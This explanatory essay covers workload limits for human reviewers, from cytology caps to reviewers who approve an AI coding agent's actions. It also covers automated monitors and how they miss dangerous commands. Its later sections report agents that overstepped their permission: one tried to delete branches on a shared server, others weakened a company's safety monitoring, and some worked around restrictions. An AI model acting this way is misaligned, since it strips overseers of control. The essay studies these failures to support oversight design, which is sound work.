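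### Four kinds of limit

An employer could limit four different things, and each addresses a different failure.

| Limit | Failure it addresses | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | Tiredness from long shifts, night work and lost sleep | 9–14 hours' duty for US airline pilots in a crew of two |
| Minutes of continuous watching | Attention that fades within a session | 20 minutes at a time for EU airport X-ray screeners |
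| Cases per hour | Hasty checks | 100 slides in a day of at least eight hours for US cervical screening |
| Systems per person | Several systems needing help at once | Three driverless taxis per remote operator in Chinese guidance |

Limits on hours, caseload and pace can't replace one another. Someone who works six hours a day, takes a break every 20 minutes and supervises a single system could still approve 600 decisions an hour. Schwab's proposed two-hour window for supervising coding agents also doesn't limit the number of decisions per hour.

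The EU AI Act's articles on human oversight set no numerical limits on hours, caseload or pace, so they leave open whether 20 seconds per case is enough. Gaube and colleagues count the time available for reviewing outputs among the organisational conditions that affect oversight.

### How many reviewers a caseload needs

Suppose an insurer's AI system makes 2,000 decisions a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one. Checking every decision once takes 100 hours a day. If reviewers work eight-hour shifts and take a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of reviewing, each has five hours and 20 minutes for checks. The insurer needs 19 reviewers a day, or 38 if two people check every decision, plus cover for holidays and illness.

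If the insurer hires only five reviewers, each decision gets 48 seconds. A limit on cases per hour would reveal the problem, but a limit on hours or continuous watching would not, because the reviewers still go home on time and take all their breaks.

Reviews can be much shorter than that. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total; at three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches.

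Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they came after treatment. A rejection after treatment can still leave a patient with a bill. The case shows how a required medical review can become little more than a signature, though it isn't evidence about how well people review AI.

### A legal caseload limit

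In cervical screening, laboratory staff called cytotechnologists look for abnormal cells on microscope slides. US regulations (eCFR) allow each person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over a working day of at least eight hours. Someone who examines slides for only four hours may do at most 50. The limit applies to a person's total across all the laboratories where they work.

The limit also applies when AI does part of the work. One approved system, made by Hologic, scans a slide, picks out suspicious cells and shows the reviewer a gallery of them. The reviewer makes the diagnosis and can look at the rest of the slide. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) tells reviewers to look at every image in the gallery, because the software doesn't rank them.

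The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, counts each case reviewed with AI alone as half a slide toward a daily limit of 100. A reviewer can do up to 200 such cases a day, an average of 2.4 minutes each over eight hours. If the reviewer also examines the whole glass slide under a microscope, the case counts as one and a half slides. In an example from the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, someone who reviews 180 cases with AI alone and six both ways has used 99 of the 100 slides.

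The regulations forbid laboratories to use the 100-slide cap as a performance target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each reviewer, based partly on a recheck of 10% of the cases the reviewer called negative, and reassess it at least every six months. This is a better model for AI oversight than a single limit for everyone because it ties the permitted caseload to measured accuracy.

The cap itself has a weaker basis. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation for the FDA, attributes it to expert consensus. Other countries have set very different limits. PathologyOutlines gives 80 slides a day for Canada, 70 for Australia and 32 for the UK. The pathology magazine CAP Today quotes an American professional recommendation that a laboratory's staff should average no more than 70 a day. New York's limit for cervical slides has been stricter than the federal one, but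 the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes raising it from 80 to 100.

### Whether more cases mean more mistakes

In Hologic's trial, 12 reviewers using its AI system had median times ranging from 46 to 148 seconds per case. The FDA found almost no relationship between a reviewer's speed and the share of abnormal slides they caught. The fastest reviewer caught 92.3% of abnormal slides and correctly cleared 93.8% of normal ones, while the slowest caught 98.0% but correctly cleared only 72.6%.

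Quick people may be more skilled than slow people, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when an employer makes someone hurry. The reviewers also worked on the trial only part time, so it couldn't show how they would perform near the end of a 200-case day.

In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) asked three cytotechnologists to speed up their work on an older system, in which software picks 22 areas of each slide for a person to examine. The cytotechnologists worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe, and then aimed to go about 15% faster again. Colleagues rechecked every slide.

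The average rose from 87 to 118 slides a day, and the time per slide fell from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes. The share of abnormal cases that the three missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, although a difference that large could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The researchers also report that the share of slides called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. Their counts for the last phase give 8.6% or 9.7%, depending on the table, so the fall was probably smaller than they say.

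The interviews afterwards help explain the effect of speed. Two of the three had used a timer to keep up. They had ignored subtle signs that would normally make them examine the whole slide, and had stopped discussing difficult cases with colleagues. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They had no assigned quota but had set one for themselves. Elsheikh notes elsewhere that some laboratories encourage staff to meet individual productivity "expectations", which the law doesn't usually treat as forbidden targets.

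Even at their fastest, the three were within the legal cap. They examined about 80% of slides only in the selected areas, which count as half a slide, and 20% both ways:

118 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5) ≈ 83 slides a day

At their usual speed, the same method gives about 66, close to the professional recommendation of 70. A study of three people is too small to settle where the limit should be, but it gives reason to doubt that everyone working within the cap has enough time.

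Studies of people who read medical images also link heavier workloads to errors, though less consistently. *Shift volume directly impacts neuroradiology error rate* examined scans read at a large US academic hospital between 2014 and 2020. Specialists made 1.59 errors per 1,000 scans on shifts with up to 26 scans, and 2.58 on busier shifts. The researchers chose the cut-off that best separated the two groups, which tends to exaggerate a difference. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* found no significant change in accuracy when average workload rose by almost half from one shift to the next.

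Time of day seems to matter more for difficult scans. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which the rate of major disagreement with a later reading was 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight for MRI scans and CT scans of blood vessels. For simpler scans, the rates were 0.13% and 0.14%. *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) suggests keeping advanced scans for the daytime where possible. An employer could do the same with complex AI decisions that can wait until morning.

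*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital that limits its radiologists to 12 consecutive hours and gives them 24 hours' rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it. Senior radiologists there corrected juniors' reports no more often at night than by day. The researchers suggest that the rest rules helped, but the juniors also handled 20 reports an hour at night, compared with 26 by day, so the effect of shorter hours can't be separated from that of a slower pace.

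### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Coding agents provide unusually detailed data on how people review a stream of requests. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026.

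A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. To measure carelessness, someone has to plant a command that a careful reviewer would refuse.

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers as they worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses an AI model to judge each command blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

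The automated check stopped 937 dangerous commands and let 116 through. The testers blocked only six of those 116, so using both would have stopped 943. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16.

The testers had nothing real at stake, so they may have been less careful than programmers protecting their own work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work with fewer interruptions. But even if ordinary users were three times as watchful as the testers, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

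Frequent requests also encourage people to stop reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Users were much more selective when Claude presented a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of them. Some of those rejections probably reflected a preference for a different design, not a safety concern, but they suggest that people think harder about one substantial proposal than about each small request in a long series.

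### When action outruns review

Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds, and a person needs 30 seconds to understand each one. An hour of the agent's work needs three hours of review. Someone supervising four agents would fall 11 hours further behind every hour. If the agents wait for approval instead, the reviewer holds up the work and has a reason to approve actions quickly.

An autopilot makes fewer demands on its supervisor than an AI system does. It has a bounded task, such as holding an altitude or following a programmed route, and it can't interpret a command to descend to 24,000 feet as permission to silence the altitude warning. Manufacturers and regulators test how it behaves when parts fail, so airlines can train pilots for the known failures. Cockpit automation can still surprise a crew, as the autothrottle did on Asiana Flight 214.

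An AI agent chooses its own steps and has to work out what its instructions allow. In one example from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user might have meant only those on their own computer.

Agents can also interfere with supervision. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported. OpenAI said the agents might just have been too persistent, but it had no satisfactory explanation. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal.

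We can't tell from these incidents how often agents behave this way, but they show that adding reviewers or shortening shifts would not be enough, because an agent may act before anyone looks or change what the reviewers can see. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which can prevent a failure before or during an action, from oversight that finds and corrects it afterwards. An organisation needs control for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a secret.

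### Alternatives to reviewing every case

**Sampling** means checking a random share of decisions thoroughly. The insurer with 2,000 decisions a day could check 200 of them in ten hours. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the sample would contain about two of the 20 mistakes. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 5%, the sample would contain about ten, which should alert the insurer to the problem.

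The argument for sampling is that an organisation learns more from a few careful checks than from many hasty ones. Cervical laboratories recheck 10% of negative cases for this reason. But sampling would leave 18 of the insurer's 20 mistaken decisions unchecked, so it doesn't protect most of the people affected. It suits decisions that people can appeal and the organisation can reverse. Manheim and Homewood add that checking past records works only if the reviewer can recognise what went wrong.

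**Staged approval** concentrates human attention on a few important points. A user might approve an agent's plan, let the agent work, and approve again before it deletes data or publishes anything. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four agent sessions at once and checks in when necessary, but reviews each step when the work affects other teams. Htin supports adding "friction" to high-stakes decisions to make people slow down and think.

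Nobody is watching the agent between the stages. It may depart from the plan or treat approval of one step as approval of another. A plan can also leave out an important detail, such as which files "old files" refers to. The person who defines the stages has to know in advance which actions are consequential.

**Automatic stops** set limits that apply without a human decision. A shop could let an agent refund up to £200 each to at most 50 customers a day, which would cap refunds at £10,000 a day. Such limits work however fast the agent acts. Manheim and Homewood compare them to the controls on a fuel injection pump, which operates too fast for human supervision.

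A fixed £200 limit on refunds allows fraudulent refunds below that amount as well as justified ones. It also blocks some legitimate work, and stopping a task halfway can itself cause harm. Manheim and Homewood argue that preset limits are sufficient without human oversight only if the designers have accounted for every relevant situation, which is much harder for an agent with internet access than for a pump. The agent must also be unable to raise its own limit.

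Automated monitors, such as Anthropic's, can check every action as it happens without tiring. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

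In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the automated monitor missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. In a later test with artificial attacks, improvements reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a monitor may also miss the agent's errors.

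Anthropic shows the monitor only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It hides the agent's explanations to keep the agent from persuading the monitor to allow an action. An organisation should also run the monitor where the agent can't alter it. Anthropic still advises users to review important changes to live infrastructure themselves, and doesn't present its check as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

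Automated monitoring leaves people with fewer but harder cases. Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions after its automated check blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to work out what the agent was trying to do, perhaps after not following its work for hours. If a company ran 100 agents and each needed one 15-minute investigation a day, the investigations would take 25 hours of skilled staff time daily, and more on a day when the same fault stopped many agents at once.
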